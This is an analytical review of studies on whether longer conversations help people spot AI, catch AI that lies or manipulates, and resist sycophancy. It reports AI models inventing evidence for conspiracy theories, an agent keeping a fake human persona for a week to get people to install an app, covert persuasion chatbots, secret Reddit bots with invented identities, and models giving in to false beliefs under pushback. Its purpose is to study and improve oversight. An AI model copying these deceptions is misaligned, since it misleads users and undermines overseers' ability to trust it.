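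Jones and Bergen also did not randomly assign people to five-minute or fifteen-minute games. They ran the studies months apart, and people may have become better at recognising AI in the meantime. People in the fifteen-minute study acted as interrogator twice instead of four times. According to Rahimov and colleagues, interrogators in the five-minute games became less accurate from round to round, so playing fewer rounds might have raised accuracy even without longer games.

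If the extra time helped, it may have helped in different ways against the two machines. Against ELIZA, interrogators were right 73% of the time after five minutes. Under the square-root rule for adding up small clues, exchanging 22 messages instead of eight should raise this to about 84%, close to the actual figure of 83%. Against LLaMa, interrogators were right only 35% of the time after five minutes, which is below chance, presumably because the persona matched their idea of a human better than many real people did. Their accuracy rose to 44% in the longer games, whereas more of the same misleading clues should have lowered it to about 27%. Perhaps the later messages contained better clues, or interrogators had time to reconsider a first impression. With so few games, chance could also explain the rise.

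The results for ELIZA also show that comparing shorter and longer games can mislead when participants choose how long to play. Within the five-minute study, accuracy was lower in longer games, but when Jones and Bergen made everyone stay for fifteen minutes, accuracy was ten points higher than in the five-minute games on Prolific. Against LLaMa, accuracy was higher in longer games even within the five-minute study.

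Extra time may have helped interrogators less because of how they used it. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, such as asking about the other player's day or job, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they wrote something bizarre or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override a model's instructions. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Either way, one minute of a more revealing approach would probably be more useful than ten more minutes of small talk.

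### When interrogators decide how long to talk

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, each interrogator sat at two laptops, one connected to a person and the other to GPT-4 Turbo. There was no time limit, and interrogators ended the game by labeling each laptop as the human or the computer with a sticky note and leaving the room. They were right in 36 of 37 games (97%), after an average of about 14 minutes.

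Other interrogators played the game Turing had proposed for comparison, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Only 16 of 37 identified the man, although their games lasted 24 minutes on average. Interrogators spent the longest on this task and were the least accurate at it, so if we compared the games only by length, more time would seem to make interrogators much less accurate.

Temtsin and colleagues avoided this mistake by accounting for the type of game when they analysed duration. They found no significant relation between a game's length and whether the verdict was correct (p = 0.17). This is weak evidence about detecting machines, though, because only one interrogator misidentified the machine, so almost all the variation that the analysis could explain came from the game between a man and a woman.

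Rahimov and colleagues cite the 97% as evidence that longer conversations help. Only four of the 74 games lasted five minutes or less, so a five-minute limit would have cut the other 70 short. But interrogators may have been sure of their answer long before they stopped. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask for a verdict at five minutes too.

GPT-4 Turbo may also have been easy to spot. Its prompt specified formal language in answers of up to two sentences, but also frequent grammatical errors, which seems an odd mixture for a student in casual conversation. The prompt also included an instruction to wait before replying, which a language model can't follow just by producing text. Unless the software added a delay, the speed of the replies could have revealed the machine. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each reply according to the length of the messages.

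Rahimov and colleagues' comparison of a two-minute test with a five-minute one can't isolate the effect of time, because the tests also differed in format, screening and pay. The format alone could have raised scores in the five-minute test. In the two-minute test, each participant's only partner was a machine, so the score was the share of people who answered "AI", and any tendency to assume that a partner was human would have lowered it. The five-minute test removed the effect of that tendency by giving participants a human and a machine to compare.

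Accuracy rose from 68% to 93% when the model had no special prompt, and from 44% to 71% when its prompt told it to imitate a person with typos, hesitation and sarcasm. These improvements are large, but each group had only 29 to 41 people. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 405 billion for Jones and Bergen's LLaMa. We can infer little from such a small model about how long people would need with a stronger one.

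Interrogators can reach high accuracy in a short game. Rahimov and colleagues describe a small study by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators talked over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and correctly identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten tests. Ten tests are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that Temtsin and colleagues' 97% may be due to something other than the lack of a time limit.

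### A conversation of 110 turns

The sharpest decline with length comes from Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*. They gave language models 100 turns of a real person's chat history and told them to continue in that person's style. A total of 236 volunteers then read pairs of short conversations on the same topic, one with the real person and one with the model, and said which was which. The table shows how often the volunteers failed to pick out the model.

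| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

In the 110-turn conversations, the model wrote both sides of the first 100 turns, with ten turns on each of ten topics. Wu and colleagues put this invented exchange into the model's prompt as if it had happened, and a person then chatted with the model for ten more turns. The judges read only those last ten, so these figures don't show that almost any judge will recognise a machine if the conversation is long enough.

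Judges in the 10-turn and 110-turn tests therefore had the same amount of evidence. The decline between them shows that the machine became easier to recognise after a long conversation, but not that judges benefit from watching for longer. When each side sent one message at a time, for example, Qwen-110B's messages went from about four words longer than the real person's to about fourteen. Qwen-110B also started to use too many emojis.

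The way Wu and colleagues generated the dialogue may have exaggerated this change. When a model writes both sides of a conversation, every earlier message is in its own style, and it may copy that style more and more strongly. If a person wrote half of the messages, the model's style might stay more natural. Newer models may also be better at maintaining a style over a long conversation than these 2024 models.

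GPT-4's pass rate fell by 13 points between three and ten turns. Judges had more to read over those turns, but the models' messages also grew longer, particularly Claude's. The decline could therefore come from judges having more evidence, the models becoming less convincing, or both.

Still, this study identifies a way that time could help even if small clues don't add up. If a machine's imitation gets worse as it goes on, an interrogator who stays long enough will see behaviour that doesn't occur in a short test. Jones and Bergen's longer games probably ended too soon to test this. Their 22 messages correspond to about 11 turns, so at that pace 110 turns would take two and a half hours. GPT-5 succeeded at fifteen minutes, but it could still fail in interviews as long as those in Kapor and Kurzweil's bet.

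### People who read or listen

Some researchers have varied the length of material that people judge without being able to ask questions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), participants compared real Reddit discussions with versions in which GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had rewritten every comment. Both versions had the same structure and roughly the same number of words. The researchers showed the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments, so participants could not choose the length.

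Overall, the 203 participants were right 61% of the time. Bouleimen and colleagues had predicted that longer discussions would be easier to judge, but found no steady improvement (p = 0.36). They then looked at each length separately. The percentages in this table are for a typical participant, calculated from their published statistical model.

| Comments shown | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
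| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

Only accuracy at eight comments was significantly higher than at one. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that readers of the longest discussions may have lost concentration. This seems plausible for people who were judging several discussions for pay, and the researchers suspected that some participants did not read every comment carefully. But the pattern came from a follow-up analysis, and chance may have raised accuracy at eight comments or lowered it at sixteen. If the decline is real, it reflects how people read rather than a lack of evidence, since an ideal judge could have ignored the last eight comments.

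These readers, like the students who read Rathi and colleagues' transcripts, could not follow up on a suspicious comment, and neither group benefited from greater length. Bouleimen and colleagues assigned the length themselves, so their results are better evidence.

Speech gives listeners evidence that text doesn't, starting from the first second. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to recorded conversations, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, and judged whether the second speaker was a person. They recognised the machine in about 84% of conversations with speech systems such as GPT-4o. Each of the nine systems passed for human less than half the time. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to flat rhythm, weak emotion and an overly agreeable manner, because the systems' logic and short-term memory were close to human level.

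The researchers found no significant relation between a recording's length and listeners' accuracy. But the recordings differed in length by less than a minute, and the researchers did not cut the same conversation to different lengths, so the longer recordings may have been harder or easier to judge for other reasons. The study is more useful for showing how much the medium matters. Listeners needed less than a minute to recognise most speaking machines, while interrogators who typed to GPT-5 for fifteen minutes did no better than chance. A judge may therefore be more likely to detect a machine in a short voice call than in a long text chat, at least until speech systems sound more natural.

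### What AI judges find in short conversations

People may fail to recognise a machine after five minutes because the conversation contains too little evidence, or because they don't know how to use the evidence. Testing AI judges on the same conversations helps to distinguish these explanations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could identify which conversation was between two people in each of 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

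GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time when it read the replies without the interrogator's questions. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78% and GPT-5.5 reached 76%. Human judges, apparently the original interrogators, were right in 55% of the same games. The short conversations therefore contained much more evidence than people used. An interrogator who could judge wording as well as GPTZero would have had little need for another ten minutes.

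The persona fooled the language models almost as well as it fooled people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time about machines without the persona, but 59% of the time about those with it. Human accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same, probably because it relies on statistical patterns in word choice, which the persona did not remove. But GPTZero identified ELIZA in only 59% of cases, whereas Claude and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA's clumsy replies are obviously mechanical to anyone who follows the conversation, but they don't have the word patterns of a modern language model.

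These results may not carry over to other machines. The conversations came from only a few models and a single persona, and Hager and colleagues trained a small program on labelled examples that picked the right conversation 78% of the time. The newest judges' training data may also have included text from these older models.

When Hager and colleagues grouped the conversations by length, none of the best AI judges improved steadily as conversations got longer. GPTZero's accuracy varied between 79% and 100%, and Claude's between 59% and 86%. People stayed near chance at most lengths. The longest groups contained few conversations, and the mix of machines may have differed between groups. Length was also chosen rather than assigned, so other differences between short and long conversations could have affected accuracy.

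AI judges don't always do better than people. In Wu and colleagues' 110-turn test, GPT-4 as a judge mistook GPT-4 for the real person 36% of the time, compared with 13% for human readers. In Li and colleagues' study, the best of nine general-purpose models judged 63% of the recordings correctly, while human listeners got 73% right. A model that Li and colleagues trained for the task reached 96%. It learnt to score features such as rhythm, stress and filler words, and combined the scores in a fixed way. Knowing what to look for and weighing it consistently may help more than extra time, as with the rule of judging human lies by detail alone.

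### Why the results conflict

Accuracy varies widely even between tests of the same length. The table includes only tests in which interrogators compared a human and a machine directly.

| Test | Time | Machine | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B told to imitate a person | 71% |
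| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4o without persona | 79% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B without special prompt | 93% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit (average 14 minutes) | GPT-4 Turbo | 97% |

The prompt accounts for much of this variation. Adding the persona to GPT-4.5 lowered interrogators' accuracy by 37 points without changing the length of the game. Accuracy against LLaMa was only nine points higher after fifteen minutes than after five, and the data are consistent with a difference of at most about twenty points, well below the effect of the persona. The model matters too, since the machines people detected most easily were either very small or had unconvincing instructions. The two studies at the bottom of the table gave people similar amounts of time but used different models and prompts,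 which could explain most of the gap between 41% and 97%.

The interrogators also differed. In the five-minute games, undergraduates were 19 points more accurate than people from Prolific against LLaMa with the persona. The undergraduates shared a campus with the human players, so they could ask about places to eat or local slang, and they asked more questions about logic and mathematics. But Jones and Bergen found that undergraduates did better with nearly every strategy, so their choice of questions was probably not the main reason for their higher accuracy.

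Pay may have affected how hard interrogators tried. Only Rahimov and colleagues are known to have paid them extra for a correct verdict, raising their pay from $0.50 to $1. Their five-minute conversations had about 14 messages, compared with eight in Jones and Bergen's. A motivated interrogator may therefore get nearly twice as much evidence in the same time, although the different websites and participants could also explain the difference in message count.

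Direct comparison can help because a judge who sees only one partner must rely on a general idea of how people write. This may explain part of the improvement between Rahimov and colleagues' two tests, but it can't explain the differences in the table, where every interrogator had a human for comparison. GPT-4.5 with a persona also fooled people who could compare it directly with a human. When the machine fits people's expectations better than the human does, comparing the two can lead the judge to the wrong answer.

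Once we allow for these differences, the studies conflict much less. None shows that extending a conversation from five to fifteen minutes reliably makes people better at detecting a strong model with a good persona, though they don't rule out a moderate improvement. For much longer conversations, the only evidence of a large effect comes from ones that the models had mostly written themselves.

### An experiment that would decide it

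Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, with experts as interrogators or with rewards for correct verdicts. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to recruit everyone from the same pool at the same time and randomly assign them to games of, say, 5, 15, 60 or 120 minutes. Every group would face the same models with the same prompts, alongside a human who stayed for the whole game. Nobody could stop early, and everyone would earn the same bonus for a correct verdict. Researchers would also include a weak machine such as ELIZA to check whether interrogators were still paying attention in the second hour.

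The number of games needed depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference like LLaMa's, they would need about 450 games at each length, with a different interrogator in each game. At two hours per game, the longest condition alone would take about 1,800 hours of the interrogators' and human players' combined time. But a fairly small study could show whether very long conversations make a large difference, since detecting a drop as large as GPT-4's between 10 and 110 turns would take only a little over 40 games at each length.

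Half of the interrogators in the longer games should also give a private verdict after five minutes and again at regular intervals. This would show when they made up their minds and whether later evidence changed them. The other half should give only a final verdict, because people may stick to an opinion once they have stated it.

Finally, one group of readers should judge the first ten turns of each long conversation, and a separate group the last ten. If readers recognise the machine more easily from the last ten, its imitation has got worse over time. If they do equally well with both excerpts but interrogators still become more accurate in longer games, the interrogators probably benefit from the extra evidence or the chance to follow up on it.

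## Catching an AI that lies or manipulates, over minutes, days and weeks

People who oversee an AI already know it is a machine and have to work out whether it is misleading them, while interrogators in a Turing test only have to decide which partner is the machine. Relevant experiments range from a few questions at a festival to eight weeks of chatbot use. Each used a different AI, task and kind of deception, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time.

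Many of these experiments also measured whether an AI influenced people, which is different from whether people noticed what it was doing. A shopper may buy the product a chatbot is promoting without suspecting anything, or may recognize the sales pitch and buy it anyway. Someone who already disagrees with a chatbot may ignore its arguments without noticing that it has an agenda. The size of a change in belief therefore doesn't prove whether people noticed the deception.

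### A few questions for two suspects

The festival game, RogueAI, directly measured whether players noticed deception. Players read a short case file about an offensive email, stolen bank passwords or a break-in at a superheroes' research laboratory. They then questioned the two suspects, who could not see each other's answers, and chose one to "shut off".

Both suspects had instructions to persuade the player to shut off the other. Because the liar didn't have to lie every time, players couldn't count on any particular answer being false. The honest suspect could also seem evasive. In the password case, for example, it would admit to an embarrassing malfunction only under pressure.

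The festival players' accuracy of 56.6% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.24, the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for judges of human liars. One might have expected the players to do better, since they asked 5.5 questions on average and could compare an honest suspect with a lying one.

Candussio and colleagues looked at whether players who used certain tactics were more accurate. The last figure in the table is calculated from their results.

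| Tactic | Sessions that used it | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing a suspect directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asking about a specific fact of the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asking what the other suspect would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Chance could explain all of these differences, although the one for accusations is close to statistical significance. If accusing a suspect made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 17. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations had already formed a view, and that the accusation let the suspect deny it convincingly. An honest suspect would deny it too, so the denial is hardly evidence. Players may also have accused suspects when they ran out of ideas, in which case the harder sessions led to the accusations.

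Questions about facts had a similar weakness. Both suspects knew the same facts, and players had no log or witness to check the answers against. In about 65% of sessions, players asked both suspects many of the same questions. This had no clear relation to accuracy, though it is a sensible way to look for differences.

The suspects did differ in how they talked. The liar used hedging words like "perhaps" in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the honest suspect, and asked the player questions about three times as often. A simple statistical classifier that used these habits, answer length and ellipses identified the liar in 75.6% of sessions, a d′ of about 1. Even just picking the suspect that wrote fewer words was correct 60.8% of the time.

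This comparison is somewhat unfair to the players. The classifier learnt from hundreds of sessions in which the researchers had marked the liar, while a new player had no such examples. But it shows that the short conversations contained much more evidence than players used. More questions would have produced more hedging, which would have helped only players who knew that hedging mattered.

Players used all eight questions in only 39% of sessions, and they were about equally accurate when they stopped earlier. But players chose when to stop, and the experiment was too small to detect the expected benefit of more questions. If players are right 56.4% of the time after eight questions, the square-root rule predicts about 54.5% after four. Even with randomly assigned limits, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 11,000 sessions at each length. The festival data are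 consistent with anything from a ten-point loss to a ten-point gain in accuracy from asking more questions.

It is also unclear how well the results apply elsewhere. The players were untrained festival visitors of different ages who used a shared computer, and Candussio and colleagues don't know how much experience the players had with chatbots. All the suspects were copies of one model, speaking Italian in three invented cases. A different model, or one that deceives for its own aims, might not hedge when it lies.

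### One conversation with a persuasive AI

Outside a game, people usually encounter a misleading AI without being asked to look for lies. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this situation with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, and discussed it with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they also allowed it to invent evidence. A fact-check in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories as false.

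The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. The table shows what happened when the researchers told newer models to argue for the theories.

| Model | Change in belief | Share of its claims rated false |
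|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and instead argued against the theory. The other three models persuaded people even though many or most of their claims were false.

These figures measure influence. Costello and colleagues measured noticing only indirectly, through participants' ratings of the AI, and didn't ask whether it had lied. In the first two experiments, people rated the model that argued for the theory as no more biased than the one that argued against it, and they thought its arguments were stronger. Across all four experiments combined, people rated the model that argued against the theory higher overall, so it is unclear which one they preferred. But the difference was small in both cases, which suggests that most people didn't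 recognise how unreliable the misleading model was. The consent form had warned them that information in the study might not be accurate.

Participants also had little time to check the model's claims. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted about five minutes, and the model made an average of 13 checkable claims for its side, or roughly one every 24 seconds. A longer conversation would have given people more time, but the model would probably have kept adding claims. Pausing to check one claim against another source might have helped more than talking for another five minutes.

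Checking claims doesn't expose every kind of deception, though. In the third experiment, GPT-4o had to use only accurate arguments. It refused to argue for the theory in some conversations but still raised belief by 4.6 points overall, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Someone who checked each statement would have found few errors and could still have come away with a false belief.

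People could end the conversation after their second message, so the experiment can't show how the results would change if conversation length were assigned. Frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, which is some evidence about long experience with AI in general. But this result combines people's responses to arguments for conspiracy theories with their responses to arguments against them. Frequent users may therefore have been more sceptical of everything the AI said, without being better at telling good arguments from misleading ones.

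Knowing that the partner is an AI may make people test it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone discussed a matter of opinion with a language model, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought of an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. An overseer who doesn't argue with a system loses the chance to see how it handles objections.

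People can feel an AI's influence without identifying its source. Tang and Shin (2026) discuss their study of chatbot advertising in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its answers*. Participants often failed to notice the adverts, yet many said the AI had influenced their decisions.

Information from outside the conversation seems to help people detect deception more quickly than conversation alone. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants were told after the misleading conversations that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversations. The second model could expose the deception because it had the first model's instructions, which an overseer may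 not have.

Telling people beforehand that a chatbot aims to persuade them can also reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card that said the chatbot was meant to persuade them and quoted its instructions. The researchers estimated that the card made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 political issues, while a simple label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the chat also helped. But a warning might make people resist an honest chatbot just as much.

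### A week with a stranger online

In a *romance-baiting* scam, the scammer spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do the trust-building part. They told 22 people, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two partners over seven days on WhatsApp, and asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained member of the research team and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants didn't know that one of them was an AI.

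The agent split long messages into short ones, made small typing errors and waited before replying. It stayed offline overnight and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners.

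The size of this difference is uncertain because few people took part. The partners also recommended different apps and gave different reasons for installing them. The human partners had only six hours of training, so real scammers might have done better. Still, after a week of regular contact, nearly half of the participants did what the AI asked.

Gressel and colleagues don't report how many participants became suspicious during the week, or when. Some had brief doubts, usually because the AI seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, and participants readily accepted excuses about being forgetful. Longer contact therefore produced the kind of mistakes that people expect to expose a deceiver, but by then the AI had a friendly relationship with participants that made an innocent explanation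 more plausible. This fits the earlier finding that trust can grow faster than people's ability to judge a partner.

After the study, the researchers told participants that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which one. This time 20 of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, because people may have reinterpreted oddities they had previously explained away. Hindsight bias can make people feel that they should have known, but it doesn't explain how so many picked the right partner. Random guessing would produce at least 20 correct answers only about six times in 100,000. Participants must have had real evidence, which they used once they knew that one partner was a machine.

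Some of the best evidence that longer contact can help comes from comparing two studies. After fifteen minutes, interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study could not reliably pick out GPT-5, even though they knew that one partner was an AI. After a week, 91% of participants in Gressel and colleagues' study could pick out the agent. But the studies also differed in their models, instructions and participants, and Gressel and colleagues had only 22 participants, so the true figure could be as low as about 70%. A fair test would need to ask some participants the same question after the first day.

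Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to three models and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models kept up the human persona in all 300 attempts, so longer questioning of this kind would only have produced more denials.

Automatic filters that examined one message at a time also failed. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 artificial conversations, each covering seven days of a romance-baiting scam, and ran three commercial filters on them. The filters flagged some conversations, but only because they misclassified innocent messages, for example as harassment. The warning signs were in how the relationship developed, so Gressel and colleagues suggest monitoring whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money.

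Studying real victims would not reveal the effect of time either, because the deceiver, rather than the judge, chooses how long contact lasts. Interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations showed that scammers drop targets who reply rarely or have persistent doubts. The people still in contact after months are therefore those who seemed most trusting at the start. If they rarely noticed the deception, researchers might wrongly conclude that long contact had made the victims less suspicious.

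### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

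The abstract reports people's attitudes but doesn't mention whether anyone noticed the covert chatbot's persuasion, so this result doesn't show that people detected it. People mostly use chatbots for other things, so the policy may rarely have come up, and eight weeks of use could have included only a few minutes of persuasion. A chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous may also argue less forcefully. In either case, people could have kept their views without suspecting the chatbot.

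The open conversation shows the reverse. The chatbot made no secret of trying to persuade people, and it changed their views much more.

The gap between 1 and 21 points may also be partly temporary. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of a conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 at a later follow-up. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 3 would remain. An influence can therefore wear off even if the person never discovers it.

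The covert chatbot's hidden behaviour also depends on a trigger, so extra weeks would help people notice it only if the policy came up more often.

### Four months of hidden bots on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users there award "deltas" to comments that change or seriously challenge their view. The Decoder reported that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots' invented identities included a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault.

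The deltas are evidence of influence, although the person who started the discussion decided whether to give one, and the count alone doesn't show whether human commenters would have earned more or fewer. Nobody systematically measured whether users noticed the deception. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, dates the researchers' message to the moderators to 17 March and the moderators' public announcement to 26 April. Both came after the experiment had ended, as did the objections from users and moderators.

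404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit as saying it hadn't known about the experiment. The university told 404 Media the results would not be published. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

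This doesn't establish that thousands of people failed to detect AI over four months. Some readers may have suspected an account and moved on. The bots were active for four months, but a user might have seen a single comment from a bot and never encountered that account again, so the experiment's length is weak evidence about the effect of long acquaintance.

A moderator who could compare all of an account's comments would have had much better evidence. An account that claims to be a trauma counsellor in one discussion might claim an incompatible background in another. Each reader sees only a few of the comments, so the evidence can grow for months without anyone comparing them. Giving one person access to the whole record could help more than giving each reader longer with a single discussion.

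### What a study of assigned duration would need

A study of deception should assign the amount of contact, as in the Turing test experiment outlined earlier, but it should also separate the effect of total time from the effect of the number of days. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to one 15-minute conversation, two hours in one sitting, 15 minutes a day for eight days, or 15 minutes a day for eight weeks. The second and third groups would both spend two hours with the AI, so a difference between them would reflect the effect of spreading out the contact.

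Within each group, half of the participants should use an honest assistant, and the other half an assistant with a hidden aim that the researchers pick at random. Including the honest assistant lets researchers separate the ability to detect deception from general suspicion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) did something similar with a chatbot that helped people choose a book. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants. Random selection lets researchers separate the effect of promotion from the appeal of the books.

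The amount of deception also matters. In one version of the study, the assistant could mislead people at a constant rate, so longer contact would include more incidents. In another, it could mislead them exactly ten times, regardless of how long the contact lasted. If longer contact helped only in the first version, the benefit would come from having more incidents to notice. If people did worse with longer contact in the second, they might be forgetting incidents or becoming too trusting.

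Researchers would need to measure noticing and influence separately. To measure noticing, they could first ask whether anything about the assistant had seemed odd, then whether it had tried to steer the participant, and finally which of five possible aims it had. Someone who guessed at the last question would be right 20% of the time. These questions would raise suspicion, so each participant should answer them only once. To find out when people notice, researchers could question different randomly chosen participants at different points. To measure influence, they could compare participants' choices with those of the honest assistant's users.

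People who drop out could distort the results. In Gressel and colleagues' study, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for reasons they said were unrelated to the study. But over eight weeks, some people might leave because they had become suspicious. Researchers should question people who leave early and analyze them as part of the group they were assigned to.

Such a study would be large but feasible. It would need about 350 people at each of the four durations to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. That is about 1,400 people in total, fewer than half as many as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited.

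Finally, the study should warn half of the participants at the start that their assistant might have a hidden aim. They would be more like professional overseers, and the rest more like ordinary users. If extra time helped only the warned group, a week without complaints from ordinary users would be poor evidence that a system was honest. Everyone who had used a deceptive assistant would need a full explanation and correction afterwards, as in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

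## Sycophancy in long conversations and the user as judge

*Sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can mislead people even when the system has no hidden plan. It makes it harder to learn about a system by talking to it, because the user's own opinions influence its answers. If an overseer mentions that an agent's work looks sound, the agent may just agree.

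Longer conversations could make sycophancy a bigger problem in two ways. The model may give in to a user who keeps pushing, and the user may grow surer of a view that only the model's agreement supports.

### How multi-turn audits work

An auditor asks the model a question with a known answer. The question often rests on a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them, and a good model corrects it. The auditor then objects repeatedly, and a scorer, usually another language model, reads each reply and records the turn at which the model gives in.

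*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which runs 500 scripted conversations of five turns each. In 200 of them, the user holds a false belief. After the model's first reply, the user expresses doubt, repeats the claim more confidently, offers an anecdote and then challenges the model directly. The main score is the average turn at which a model first gives way, and the best possible score is 5. Of the 17 models, DeepSeek-R1 did best on false beliefs with 3.21, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.92. GPT-4o held out much longer in debates (4.67), where the researchers had told it which side to defend and the user only repeated that they disagreed.

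In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked three small models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers up to seven times. In one set of tests, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% after one challenge to 30% after seven. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 29% to 5%, but it had already reached 6% by the third challenge. Claude Haiku changed its answer far more often when its first one was wrong, however, and giving up a wrong answer can be sensible rather than sycophantic.

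A script can't respond to what the tested model writes, so *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who is certain of a false belief, finds a new argument every turn and never concedes, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own words, so vague or half-hearted replies didn't count. The table shows how often newer models had collapsed by turns 5 and 25, with 100 conversations of each kind per model.

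| Model | False beliefs, turn 5 | False beliefs, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include two to eight conversations per model in which the first reply already failed to correct the mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the replies, including its own, which may have biased its results. A human annotator agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

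How the user argues matters as well as how long. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 20% of conversations that followed SYCON-Bench's script and in 50% of those with the simulated user. The model's position weakened on 44% of turns that used an emotional appeal and on 20% to 26% of turns that used other tactics. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

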